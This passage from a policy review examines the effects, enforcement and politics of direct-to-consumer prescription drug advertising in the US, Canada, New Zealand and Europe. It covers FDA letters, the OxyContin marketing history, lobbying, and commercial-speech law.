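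Even with DTCA allowed, the model predicts 24% less detailing for asthma drugs than companies actually did and about 17% less for cholesterol drugs, though it is within 3% for depression and ulcer drugs. The largest estimated loss of profit is in asthma, the market the model fits worst. The simulation also holds prices fixed and leaves out patients' health. Its data end in 2014, before online clinics and paid influencers became important, and it has only two channels, so it cannot show money moving to a third.

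The profit figures still give some support to Alpert and Sood's suggestion that a ban might reduce investment in new drugs. Private companies fund about 80% of drug research, and the simulated losses fall on branded drugs, whose makers do most of that research. Dubois and Pakes did not estimate how much research would be lost.

### Where searchers went in 2009

When companies stop advertising, their audience may look elsewhere. In March 2009 FDA sent warning letters to 14 companies about search-engine advertisements for 48 drugs. The advertisements were three lines long and did not mention risks. One for the cancer drug Xeloda said what the drug treated and linked to a website that listed the risks, but FDA decided the link was not enough. FDA had not banned search advertisements, but companies could not fit both a claim and the risks into three lines. *How Do Restrictions on Advertising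 Affect Consumer Search?* (Chiou and Tucker, 2020) found that the share of the companies' websites with search advertisements fell from about 50% in March to 10% in April.

Chiou and Tucker tracked what a large panel of Americans clicked after searching the three main search engines for conditions and symptoms, such as "hypertension" or "hair loss". After the letters, the average drug-company site's share of the clicks from a search fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The average share rose by 0.5 points for sites outside FDA's control, such as foreign pharmacies, sellers of herbal remedies and sites about marijuana, and by 0.4 points for forums and other sites that users write. It rose by about 0.4 points for government and non-profit sites too.

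These shifts are small, and the evidence for them is mixed. The same months of 2008 showed no similar change, and the fall was concentrated among companies that removed all their advertisements. However, the fall for drug-company sites and the rise for non-profit sites were only marginally significant. The researchers also found no significant change in searches for medical devices, which the letters did not affect. But they had few device searches, and the estimated rise for unregulated sites was larger there (0.9 points) than in the main result, so this check can't rule out a general trend.

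Some of the sites that gained visitors may have been risky. Only 8 of the 170 pharmacy sites in the data were certified by a recognised body. When Bate, Jin and Mathur ordered drugs from foreign pharmacies, some uncertified ones sent drugs with the wrong ingredients, but no certified ones did. Chiou and Tucker saw only the first site each searcher visited, so they could not tell whether anyone bought a fake drug or benefited from reading a government page.

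Companies did not visibly move the money to television, radio or magazines in April 2009. Some found ways to keep their search advertisements. Eli Lilly's advertisement for the impotence drug Cialis offered only an "Official Site" and a free trial voucher, so it was in effect a reminder advertisement. People who searched for a drug by name could still reach the company's site through the ordinary results, so the restriction had less effect on people who already knew the brand. Google eventually changed its format to satisfy FDA, and the advertisements returned. The study therefore measures a gap of a few months, and people might have learned to find better sources if the gap had lasted longer.

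### How companies used Canada's exceptions

Canada offers a longer record of what companies do when a ban has gaps. It has allowed disease-awareness advertisements since 1996 and reminder advertisements since 2000. According to figures that Mintzes and colleagues compiled, companies spent about C$43 million on unbranded advertising from 1995 to 2000, roughly four times what they spent on branded advertising. The unbranded total includes advertisements that promoted only a company's image, so spending on disease awareness was lower. One typical entry was AstraZeneca's "acid reflux information".

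From 2002 companies spent more on reminder advertisements than on unbranded ones. Unbranded spending fell from C$10.9 million in 2001 to C$5.7 million in 2003. It then rose to C$14.8 million in 2006, its highest level in the period, while branded spending also reached a record. Companies seem to have shifted from unbranded to reminder advertisements at first and later increased both.

Reminder advertisements are most useful for drugs whose purpose the audience already knows. That probably explains why Viagra accounted for 26% of branded spending from 2001 to 2006, and why nine of the 15 most advertised products were contraceptives, impotence drugs or acne treatments. Reminder advertisements leave out side effects, but official safety advisories had warned about the side effects of five of the eight drugs that companies advertised heavily on Canadian television in 2005 and 2006. Canadians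 saw less drug advertising than Americans did, but the advertising they saw told them less about the risks.

Drug companies also ran advertisements in Canada of a kind that their industry association had advised against in the United States. In July 2005 the US association issued voluntary guidelines against reminder advertisements on television. Spending on these advertisements in Canada rose in 2006, and every company that spent heavily on them there belonged to the association or had a sister company that did.

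Still, companies replaced only a small part of what the ban prevented. Between 1995 and 2006, US spending on DTCA per person averaged 24 times Canada's, and in 2006 it was 17 times Canada's. The gap in what people saw was smaller, since many Canadians watched American commercials.

### Limits on sales visits at US hospitals

Some restrictions have changed prescribing without other promotion making up the difference. Between 2006 and 2012, a number of US academic medical centres (hospitals linked to medical schools) limited visits by sales representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared prescribing at 19 centres before and after the new rules with that of similar doctors in the same regions who had no such rules. It covered about 25,000 doctors and 262 drugs. According to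 ENTtoday, a magazine for ear, nose and throat doctors, the average market share of drugs that representatives promoted fell by 1.7 percentage points from 19.3%, while the share of other drugs rose by 0.84 points.

None of the centres shut representatives out completely. The most common rule was a ban on meals and small gifts, according to *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior* (Rea, 2017), an account from Carnegie Mellon University, where several of the researchers worked. Larkin suggests that the gifts themselves may influence doctors, since prescribing changed even though the visits continued.

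The strictest centres also kept representatives out of areas where doctors treat patients, and penalised both representatives and doctors who broke the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the 11 centres with stricter policies (Psychiatric News, 2017). It did so at nine of the 19 centres overall (I.M. Matters, 2017), so only one of the eight with looser rules saw a significant change. Promoted drugs for insomnia, acid reflux and attention deficit disorder each lost more than five points of market share, but the changes for diabetes drugs and antipsychotics were not statistically significant.

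The centres chose their own rules, so their doctors may have been changing their habits anyway, and Larkin acknowledges that the study can't definitively prove cause and effect. Displacement could also have inflated the result. If representatives spent the time they saved on nearby doctors without restrictions, those doctors would have prescribed more of the promoted drugs, widening the gap between them and doctors at the centres. A few hospitals were too small a market to change a company's national television budget, so the study can't show whether a nationwide limit on detailing would lead to more DTCA.

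Companies may find personal contact hard to replace. *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, a 2026 review, concludes that companies have kept sales visits and added digital promotion, and that the relationship with the sales representative still influences doctors most.

In an editorial about the hospital study, Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned that these limits could also deprive doctors of a source of education about new drugs if nothing replaced the visits. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, found that organisations and areas that restricted detailing adopted new medicines less often and more slowly. Whether this harms patients depends on the medicine. Slower adoption would have protected people from the painkiller Vioxx, but it would also delay access to a drug that is better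 than its rivals.

### The states that deterred OxyContin marketing

Five US states had prescribing rules that discouraged Purdue Pharma from promoting its opioid painkiller OxyContin, though the rules did not restrict promotion. California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to use a state form with three copies when they prescribed tightly controlled drugs, including strong opioids. The doctor kept one copy, the pharmacy kept another, and the third went to a state agency that looked for irregular prescribing. These "triplicate" programmes were decades old, or nearly so, when Purdue launched OxyContin in 1996 and promoted it mainly by sending representatives to doctors.

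*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) uses Purdue's internal documents from court cases. Before OxyContin's launch, Purdue's focus groups found that doctors in the triplicate states disliked the extra work and worried about government scrutiny. The research firm advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states".

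In 2000, OxyContin distribution per person was more than 2.5 times as high in states without triplicate programmes as in states with them. Before 1996, overdose death rates followed similar trends in both groups but were higher in the triplicate states. Within a few years of OxyContin's launch, they were lower there. The researchers estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017 if they had had triplicate programmes at the launch.

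Distribution of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that the forms did not cover, was almost the same per person in both groups of states, so doctors in the triplicate states do not seem to have substituted it for OxyContin. Purdue also could not easily get around the rule by changing its methods, because the forms made doctors less willing to prescribe the drug however Purdue promoted it. A ban on commercials, by contrast, leaves a company free to persuade people in other ways.

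The forms might have reduced deaths by changing doctors' habits, regardless of what Purdue did. Indiana and Michigan help to separate the two explanations because they ended their triplicate programmes in 1994, two years before the launch. Overdose deaths there rose as fast as in states that had never had such a programme, which points to marketing. Alpert, Evans and colleagues have no state-level figures for Purdue's spending at the launch. They rely on its stated plans and on later records, which show that OxyContin payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016 were 44% to 71% higher per person in the other states. Purdue sent its representatives to the doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, which would explain why the gap outlasted the programmes, which all five states had ended by 2004.

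The comparison between states can't show what would have happened if every state had required triplicate forms, because Purdue could concentrate on the states that didn't. Under a national rule, it would have had to work harder to persuade reluctant doctors or accept much lower sales.

The timing of a restriction matters too. In 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to abuse, but by then many people were dependent on opioids. Earlier research found that users then switched to heroin, and that heroin deaths rose faster in states where more people had misused OxyContin. Alpert, Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths also rose faster in states that had no triplicate programme at the launch, although the difference was not statistically significant. From 2014, a much clearer gap opened in deaths from synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. The triplicate states had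 limited OxyContin before many people became dependent on it, so fewer people there looked for a substitute.

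## How well are drug promotion rules enforced?

A rule on drug advertising protects people only if someone notices a violation and acts while the advertisement is still running. In the United States, the FDA does this job and sends enforcement letters only after an advertisement has appeared. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Sweden leave much of the job to bodies set up by advertisers or drug companies.

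### What FDA can do about a misleading advertisement

A US drug company has to send FDA each advertisement when it first runs. It can also ask for comments on a draft, though it generally doesn't have to. If FDA finds a violation, it may send the company an untitled letter, in which it asks the company to stop using the advertisement and any others that make similar claims. For more serious violations, it may instead send a warning letter, in which it also asks the company to run a correction.

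Neither kind of letter forces a company to do anything, and companies can't challenge one in court because judges don't treat it as a final decision. But FDA generally makes the letters public, and the law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *FDA Begins Crackdown on Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising* (2025) that they can have significant indirect effects on companies. If a company keeps breaking the rules, FDA can go to court to have the drug seized, and since 2007 it has also been able to impose fines.

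FDA has to review an advertisement before it can write a letter about it, and *Prescription Drugs* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that FDA reviewed only a small portion of the consumer material it received. Staff said they checked every broadcast advertisement, and companies submitted only 337 finished ones in 2005. For everything else, FDA did not record which items it had reviewed and had no system for identifying the most important ones. In testimony to Congress, also titled *Prescription Drugs*, GAO's health care director, Marcia Crosse (2008), reported that submissions had grown from about 6,000 in 1999 to 21,000 in 2007. The consumer advertising group had seven reviewers, or one for every 3,000 items.

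### Why the letters became rare

The FDA's promotion office sent companies 156 letters in its busiest year of the late 1990s and five in 2024. These totals combine warning and untitled letters and cover promotion to doctors as well as to the public.

| Year | Letters | Year | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 156 | 2015 | 9 |
| 2002 | 28 | 2016 | 11 |
| 2007 | 19 | 2017 | 4 or 5 |
| 2008 | 20 | 2018 (to October) | 7 |
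| 2009 | 41 | 2019 | 10 |
| 2010 | 52 | 2020 | 6 |
| 2011 | 31 | 2021 | 6 |
| 2012 | 28 | 2022 | 4 |
| 2013 | 24 | 2023 | 5 |
| 2014 | 9 | 2024 | 5 |

The figures up to 2007 come from FDAnews' *OPDP Enforcement Letters in 2017 Hit Record Low* (2018), and those for 2008 to 2018 from Jawed's master's thesis, *Changes in the Rate of FDA Warning Letters and Untitled Letters* (2019). Later figures come from JD Supra's *2019 Year in Review*, the blog Eye on FDA, Policy & Medicine (2023) and Hall Render's *Five OPDP Letters in 2024* (2024). The counts don't agree perfectly. For example, *Medical Marketing in the United States, 1997-2016* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2019) puts the 156 letters in 1997.

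Meanwhile, Schwartz and Woloshin found, the material companies submitted to FDA rose from 34,182 items in 1997 to 97,252 in 2016, so FDA went from sending one letter for every 219 items to one for about every 8,800. GAO, counting only letters about consumer advertising, also found a decline, from between 15 and 25 a year in 1997 to 2001 to between 8 and 11 a year in 2002 to 2005, and only two in 2007.

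The number of letters fell partly because of a policy change in 2002, when FDA's lawyers began reviewing every draft to show companies that the agency was prepared to go to court. The average time between starting a letter about consumer advertising and sending it rose from two weeks to about four months, and then to more than five. FDA never sent ten of the drafts that reached the lawyers between 2002 and 2005, five of them because the lawyers found too little legal support. But the decline started earlier. *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration* shows that FDA's notices of violation to drug companies, an older name for untitled letters, fell from 143 in 1998 to 65 in 2001. They then dropped to 26 in 2002, so the lawyers' review seems to have deepened the decline.

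Jawed suggests that court rulings on free speech explain the later decline. FDA's letters fell from 52 in 2010 to 9 in 2014. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses, and in 2015 a New York court ruled that FDA could not stop a company from truthfully promoting one. However, these rulings protected truthful statements about unapproved uses, which were not the main subject of FDA's letters. Of the 635 violations Jawed counted, 53 involved an unapproved use or a wider group of patients than FDA had approved, while 223 involved missing or played-down risks. The rulings may have made FDA more cautious in general, but they did not give companies a right to leave out side effects.

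Another explanation, from Janet Woodcock, then head of FDA's drug centre, is that FDA was choosing to act on violations that could harm patients (Pharmaceutical Executive, *High-Risk Marketing Violations Draw Scrutiny*, 2018). Companies may also have been behaving better. From 2006 the industry association's guidelines asked them to submit new television commercials to FDA before broadcast, and reviewers were spending most of their time on drafts, where corrections are not made public. Woloshin told reporters that overwhelmed regulators were the more likely reason (Insurance Journal, 2019). The number of letters can't show which explanation is right, because FDA would send few letters if companies behaved well and also if nobody was checking. Telling the difference would require a regular audit of a random sample of advertisements.

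### How long misleading advertisements ran

GAO examined the 19 letters about consumer advertising that FDA sent in 2004 and 2005, which covered 31 advertisements. On average, FDA sent its letter about eight months after the material first ran. Companies had already stopped using 16 of the 31, on average more than four months before the letter, so the letters came too late to shorten those campaigns. Another 14 were still in use after about seven months, and companies withdrew them when FDA asked. In Shapiro's antidepressant study, 90% of a commercial's effect on the choice of brand was gone within two months. If that holds for other drugs, most letters arrived after the advertisement had already had most of its effect.

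Corrections took even longer. FDA asked for a correction in all six of its warning letters, and the companies complied five months to almost a year later. Misleading advertisements for one allergy medicine ran from April to October 2004. FDA sent its letter in April 2005, and the correction appeared in January 2006.

Some companies also repeated violations. From 1997 to 2005 FDA sent letters about consumer advertising for 89 drugs, and 25 of those drugs drew more than one letter. In 1999 it told the maker of Ditropan XL, a drug for overactive bladder, that a mailing had not made clear that the trials included only patients already known to respond to the active ingredient or a similar drug. Two years later it objected to the same omission in a commercial and a magazine advertisement.

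After 13 of the 19 letters, companies also found and withdrew other consumer material with similar claims, as many as 27 pieces in one case. GAO's evidence is about 20 years old, but the delays have continued. Latham & Watkins report that some of the material FDA objected to in September 2025 dated from March 2024.

### Letting the industry police itself

New Zealand's system should avoid some of this delay because many companies use the advertisers' association's pre-vetting service, which checks advertisements before they run. Pre-vetting can stop a misleading claim before the public sees it, which FDA's letters cannot do. But checkers can only apply existing rules, and New Zealand's law doesn't require an advertisement to name the drug's main risks. After publication, anyone can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority, whose complaints board can ask the advertiser to withdraw the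 advertisement but cannot fine anyone. The system doesn't catch everything. The maker of Flixotide changed its 2002 asthma commercial only after Pharmac sued.

Britain and Sweden ban advertising prescription drugs to the public, so their self-regulatory bodies deal mainly with promotion to doctors. Both bodies enforce codes written by the drug companies' own associations. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden 2004–2012* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) examines their rulings. Over those nine years, the British body found companies in breach in 597 cases and the Swedish one in 536, more than one a week in each country. Most violations were misleading claims.

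The Swedish body found almost half of its cases by monitoring advertisements itself. The British body found only two that way, and the rest began with complaints or in other ways. A system that waits for complaints is likely to miss violations that no rival company or doctor reports.

The penalties were small. Companies together paid an average of €765,000 a year in Britain and €447,000 in Sweden, or about €5,000 and €14,000 per €100 million of sales. About a fifth of the breaches were serious, and seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each. The researchers concluded that the industry's conduct fell well short of its own codes, though they noted that how common violations are can't be judged from rulings.

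The British body found more breaches, 66 a year in a much smaller market, probably because it was looking harder. Its higher count doesn't show that British companies break the rules more than American ones. Self-regulators can also go further than fines. In 2023 the British association suspended Novo Nordisk, the maker of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, for two years after it paid for training courses for health professionals that were disguised promotion.

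### The crackdown of September 2025

On September 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum directing HHS and FDA to act against misleading drug advertisements. The same day, FDA announced that it was sending thousands of letters to drug companies and about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters to those with deceptive advertisements.

The thousands of letters were copies of one general notice to every company with an approved drug, and the law firm Covington points out that the notice did not accuse anyone of a specific violation. The cease-and-desist letters were ordinary warning and untitled letters. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts 74 formal letters to drug manufacturers in 2025, made up of 10 warning letters and 64 untitled letters. FDA sent 61 of the 74 on September 9, according to EMARKETER's *FDA Drug Ad Enforcement Surged in 2025* (2026). That day it also sent 58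 warning letters about weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs that pharmacies had mixed themselves. That makes about 119 formal actions in one day, far more than in the previous decade.

FDA made its earlier record look worse than it was. In its announcement, it contrasted more than a hundred warning letters a year in the past with one in 2023 and none in 2024, leaving out the nine untitled letters it sent in those two years. Untitled letters also made up most of the earlier total, at least for consumer advertising, where only 6 of the 98 letters from 1997 to 2001 were warning letters. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, claimed that the agency sent no enforcement letters in 2024, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA chief blames decades of regulatory failure for misleading pharma ads*, but it sent five. Some of FDA's evidence about advertising was also old. It claimed that 88%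 of advertisements for top-selling drugs came from people or organisations that ignored the fair balance rules, which Levy (2025), in *FDA's Crackdown on Deceptive Ads*, traced to a study of YouTube videos from September 2009.

The 2025 letters aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. FDA used to group its objections to several advertisements for a drug in one letter, but in 2025 it often sent a separate letter for each, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* (2025). Hall Render's *A Turning Point for OPDP* (2025) describes one company that received three letters about the same diabetes and heart drug, with much the same complaint in each. Most of the untitled letters cited no particular rule. The heads of FDA's drug and biologics centres signed the September letters, rather than the promotion specialists, whose office had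 lost many staff in April. FDA said it used AI to find and review advertisements, but it has not explained how, or how closely people checked the results.

Of the 74 letters to manufacturers, 42 were about television commercials. FDA often objected to commercials that presented the main risks with small text, rapid scene changes, dancing or fast music. In several untitled letters, FDA's only complaint was about distracting pictures. The evidence for this objection is weak, because FDA's own experiment did not find that cheerful or inconsistent pictures reduced understanding. FDA also objected to exaggerated claims of benefit, such as a before-and-after story implying that every patient with a rare joint tumour would get their old life back.

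FDA continued to send letters about drug advertisements in 2026. *Beyond The Fine Print* (2026), by three lawyers in Life Science Leader, describes objections to missing or minimised risks, broad claims about how well a drug works, and advertisements that didn't make clear which patients a drug was approved for. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Don't Stop Me Now* (2026) also lists unsupported claims about quality of life and implied comparisons with other drugs. In both accounts, FDA judged the overall impression an advertisement leaves, so a company could not fix a misleading advertisement by adding small print. This legal standard is old, but FDA is now applying it more often.

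### Why television spending rose afterwards

Drug companies spent $4.95 billion on television and streaming advertisements for prescription drugs between October 2025 and March 2026, up 53% from $3.23 billion a year earlier. The number of advertised brands rose from 138 to 153. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported these figures from an analysis by the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade body for companies that sell television advertising. The bureau used Nielsen data, so the totals are probably sound. But it interpreted the rise as a sign that drug companies consider television a safe place to advertise, a belief that benefits its members. It noted that 96% of the warning letters concerned digital promotion.

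We can learn little from that percentage about the makers of approved drugs, because nearly all the warning letters went to online sellers of pharmacy-mixed drugs. The makers of approved drugs mostly received untitled letters, and more than half of all their letters were about television ads.

The rise in spending doesn't show that enforcement failed, because FDA was enforcing rules about the content of advertisements, and a company can obey them all and still buy more airtime. Obeying them may even raise spending, since longer commercials give companies more time to explain risks but cost more. The share of commercials longer than 30 seconds rose from 76% to 82%, but it had been rising since 2024, so the letters may not be the cause.

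We don't know what companies would have spent without the crackdown. Spending was 13% higher than a year earlier in the last quarter of 2025 and 94% higher in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the increase came several months after the letters. Seven brands that had never been on television accounted for up to $208 million, about an eighth of the increase. Companies may also have been launching other new products, paying more for airtime during the Winter Olympics, or advertising before FDA's planned rule makes commercials longer. The spending figures don't measure what share of commercials broke the rules before and after September 2025, which we would need to know to judge the enforcement.

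Latham & Watkins read FDA's statements as an attempt to discourage direct-to-consumer advertising altogether by making compliance impractical. If that was the aim, the figures show that the letters had not achieved it by March 2026.

### Promotion outside the usual channels

FDA's system works best when a manufacturer submits its own commercial. It works less well with online clinics, which can advertise a drug, employ the doctor who prescribes it and arrange its delivery. The section of US law on prescription drug advertisements applies to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor, and a clinic may be none of these. Many clinics have sold "compounded" versions of GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, the class that includes Wegovy. Pharmacies mix these versions, and FDA has not approved them. In its 58 warning letters, FDA challenged claims including that the compounded drugs were the same as the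 approved ones. It could act because the drugs were unapproved. It would be harder for FDA to act against a clinic that advertised an approved drug with a one-sided message.

Online clinics may also receive more requests prompted by advertising. Willis, Tham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 98 people in Colorado and Missouri for *Medical Students and Clinicians' Perceptions of Social Media Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*. Those who worked both online and in person reported more requests for drugs that patients had seen on social media than those who worked only in person (3.15 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But 85 of the 98 were medical students, so the survey is only weak evidence of what practising doctors see.

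Influencer posts present a different problem because they look like personal advice. Three of FDA's five letters in 2024 involved celebrities. One objected to a 40-second Instagram video in which the designer Nate Berkus praised a frown-line injection. He danced in the video while getting ready for an evening out. The drug's approved use stayed on screen throughout, but the risks appeared in small, fast-moving type only after the screen had gone black for several seconds. In 2010 and 2012, FDA had sent the company advisory comments about how it presented risks and benefits.

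A company is responsible for what it pays an influencer to say. In 2025, FDA tried to extend that responsibility by sending warning letters to Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk about a 42-minute Oprah Winfrey programme on weight loss. The programme featured company executives and medical consultants who had received money from the two companies. The companies had not sponsored it, and the consultants seemed to be speaking for themselves, but FDA also held the companies responsible for the consultants' statements. King & Spalding, a law firm that represents drug companies, calls this a drastic shift in policy. FDA's concern is reasonable, because viewers can't easily discount advice when they don't know who has paid the speaker. But if applied broadly, this approach could make companies responsible for opinions they had no part in.

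Bans on DTCA don't remove these problems. In July 2025 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, the self-regulatory body for advertising in general, ruled against nine advertisements for prescription weight-loss drugs, including an Instagram post by a television personality. It was already illegal to advertise prescription drugs to the public. The advertisers were mostly online pharmacies and clinics. There are more of these than there are drug manufacturers, and they have less to lose from a public reprimand.

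## How have drug companies shaped the rules?

Drug companies have also tried to influence the laws on DTCA. They failed to get Europe to relax its ban. In New Zealand and the United States, they have so far succeeded in keeping what the law already allowed.

### Two failed attempts to relax the European ban

In July 2001 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, suggested a five-year trial in which companies could give the public information about prescription medicines for AIDS, asthma and diabetes. Supporters said Europeans were already reading American websites and would be better served by regulated information in their own languages. Consumer groups saw the trial as a first step towards DTCA. The European Parliament rejected it in October 2002 by 494 votes to 42.

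In December 2008 the Commission tried again with a proposal that kept the ban on advertising but let companies publish "information" about prescription medicines in health publications, on websites and in reply to questions from the public. Opponents doubted that anyone could reliably tell a company's information from its advertising. Canada's experience supports that doubt. Companies there took a 1996 policy paper on the same distinction as approval for disease-awareness advertisements. In November 2010 Parliament rewrote the proposal so that patients could look up the information, but companies could not publish it in newspapers or magazines or broadcast it. National governments never agreed on a version, and the Commission eventually withdrew the proposal.

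The companies had sympathetic officials in the Commission's industry department, which was responsible for medicines in 2008 and drafted the proposal. But they also needed the agreement of national governments, which pay for much of Europe's prescription drugs and would have borne the cost of any extra prescribing. That probably hurt the proposal, though it can't be the whole explanation, because New Zealand's government also pays for most medicines and has kept DTCA. A simpler difference is that European companies needed a new law to start advertising, while New Zealand's campaigners need one to stop it.

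### New Zealand's unfinished reforms

Toop and colleagues urged New Zealand's health minister to ban DTCA in 2003. The government was then planning a joint medicines regulator with Australia, which bans DTCA, and this gave the two countries a chance to align their rules. The New Zealand government shelved the necessary bill in 2007 because it lacked the votes in Parliament. *Reducing the prescription?* (Dobbs, Hardcastle and Reid, 2025) describes decades of unfinished efforts to replace New Zealand's medicines law.

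New Zealand's Therapeutic Products Act 2023 came closest to banning direct-to-consumer drug advertising, but it only gave a future government the power to restrict it. The bill allowed such advertising when ministers introduced it in November 2022, though the regulator could restrict advertisements, according to a New Zealand Government statement. The government strengthened those controls in the last week of debate. Inside Government reported that the minister said this followed experts' concerns that direct-to-consumer marketing "causes undue harm", and that the changes would allow later regulations to restrict it. Parliament passed the Act on July 18, 2023, with the National and ACT parties opposed.

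No government used that power. National, which had promised repeal, formed a coalition after the October 2023 election, and Parliament repealed the Act in late 2024, before its main provisions took effect. The repeal ended the best chance that campaigners against DTCA had, though drug advertising was not prominent among the stated reasons for it. National had argued in 2023 that the bill restricted imports and overreached, according to The Hugo Group, a consultancy. TheLawyerMag's *Therapeutic Products Act scrapped amid concerns over costs and innovation barriers* reports that the associate health minister, Casey Costello, said the Act risked overregulating low-risk products and creating unnecessary costs.

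Costello set out the replacement in a paper to ministers, the Office of the Associate Minister of Health's *Medical Products Bill* (2025). It recommends that New Zealand keep DTCA because Costello had "not seen any evidence that it causes significant harm". It also recommends a power to restrict specific harmful practices by regulation, such as advertising to children or advertising weight-loss products. Cabinet agreed in August 2025. On DTCA, the new bill would therefore do much the same as the Act that Parliament repealed.

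Costello's reason is weaker than it sounds, because researchers have hardly studied the effects of DTCA in New Zealand. Officials prepared a formal impact assessment for the paper's proposals on pharmacy ownership but not for those on advertising, which the Ministry for Regulation decided did not need one. Officials consulted industry on the proposals, as well as public bodies including Pharmac. The paper mentions criticism from "some individuals and professional associations" in a single clause. Industry therefore had access to officials, but we can't tell whether that access changed the decision.

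DTCA remains lawful in New Zealand in late 2026 under the Medicines Act 1981. According to McBeth (2026), health ministry official Tim Vines told a conference in June that the government would not introduce the bill before the November election. The ministry has provisionally scheduled the bill for early 2027 and plans a two-year transition after that, so the 1981 Act will probably govern drug advertising until at least 2029. The schedule also depends on what the government decides after the election. The Advertising Standards Authority's updated code has applied to all therapeutic advertising since July 1, 2026.

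### Trade agreements

The US government has promoted direct-to-consumer drug advertising abroad on its companies' behalf. Gleeson and Menkes (2017), in *Trade Agreements and Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Pharmaceuticals*, trace a clause through three agreements. The first, with Australia, took effect in 2005 and required each country to let manufacturers give the public truthful information about approved drugs on their websites. Australia kept its ban because the clause covered only information "as is permitted to be disseminated" under each country's own laws. The next agreement, with South Korea, omitted those words. South Korea began to allow advertising of prescription drugs for some infectious diseases in 2008, the year after signing the agreement, but Gleeson and Menkes could not establish that the agreement was the reason.

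The Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed and then abandoned in 2017, restored the reference to domestic law, but it would also have let a foreign company take a government to an international tribunal and claim compensation for a new law that harmed its investment. Eli Lilly had used a similar provision against Canada, seeking C$500 million after Canadian courts revoked two of its patents. It lost, but defending such a case costs a government about $8 million on average, and Gleeson and Menkes argue that the threat alone can deter a country from acting. They give no example of a country that dropped a restriction on DTCA for this reason.

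### What companies spend in Washington

The pharmaceutical and health product industry spent $4.7 billion lobbying the US federal government from 1999 to 2018, an average of $233 million a year and more than any other industry, according to Olivier Wouters's *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry in the United States, 1999-2018* (2020). The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association, accounted for $422 million. The industry also gave $414 million to federal candidates, parties and outside groups, and $877 million to state candidates and committees. Of the 20 senators and 20 representatives who received the most from the industry, 39 sat on committees that handled health legislation.

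Spending has since risen. The industry spent more than $380 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a non-profit that compiles the official reports. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 30% above Wouters's average.

We can learn little about drug advertising from these totals, because companies don't have to divide their lobbying costs by subject. They probably spend most of the money on prices, patents and Medicare, where they have more at stake. The totals also leave out what companies give to patient groups and spend on advertising campaigns about policy. Even complete totals would not show what effect the money had. Companies may give to committee members to change their votes, to reward those who already agree with them, or to be heard. They also sometimes lose, as in 2022, when Congress gave Medicare the power to negotiate some drug prices despite the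 industry's years of heavy lobbying.

One decision is more informative, though it doesn't settle the question either. An early version of the 2007 drug safety law would have let the FDA bar direct-to-consumer advertising of a new drug for up to two years. Drug companies, advertisers and broadcasters opposed this, and Congress instead authorized fines for misleading advertisements. The result fits what the lobbyists wanted, but senators also worried that the courts would strike down a ban. The influence of lobbying is hard to separate from that of legal concerns because the industry also argued that a ban would be unconstitutional.

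### Media companies as allies

Media companies also have a reason to defend DTCA, because they sell the advertising space. In November 2026 the Video Advertising Bureau, a television trade body, published an 81-page guide in favour of prescription drug commercials. It had argued in an earlier publication that a ban would disproportionately harm minority groups. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, reports the guide's estimate that drug companies spent $6.9 billion on television and $18.7 billion on digital advertising in 2025. These figures are rough, since some of the bureau's spending figures don't match those it published in May, but online platforms clearly have a large stake too.

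Drug advertising is one of radio's most profitable categories, according to Radio Ink's *FDA Moves Closer to Rule That Could Push Pharma Ads Off Radio*. The News/Media Alliance, which represents newspaper and magazine publishers, has joined a coalition of advertising interests, even though a rule that makes broadcast commercials harder to run could move some of that money to print. In *FDA Announces Proposed Rule on Direct-to-Consumer Advertising* (2026), the Alliance asks its members how the rule could affect their revenue and points out that digital advertisements rely on the same exemption as broadcast commercials.

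Media companies have sometimes led the challenges to advertising bans. In 2005 CanWest, then one of Canada's largest owners of newspapers and television stations, sued to overturn the country's ban on DTCA, arguing that it violated freedom of expression. CanWest ran into financial trouble and the case stalled in 2009, so Canadian courts never ruled on that argument.

### How US courts limit advertising rules

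The constitutional protection for American drug advertising began with pharmacists. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia law that stopped them from advertising the prices of prescription drugs. Four years later, in a case about an electricity company, *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission*, the Court set out the test that judges still use for restrictions on commercial speech:

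1. The speech must concern a lawful activity and not be misleading. If it fails this step, the Constitution doesn't protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. Later rulings interpret this as a reasonable fit, so the government doesn't have to find the mildest rule possible.

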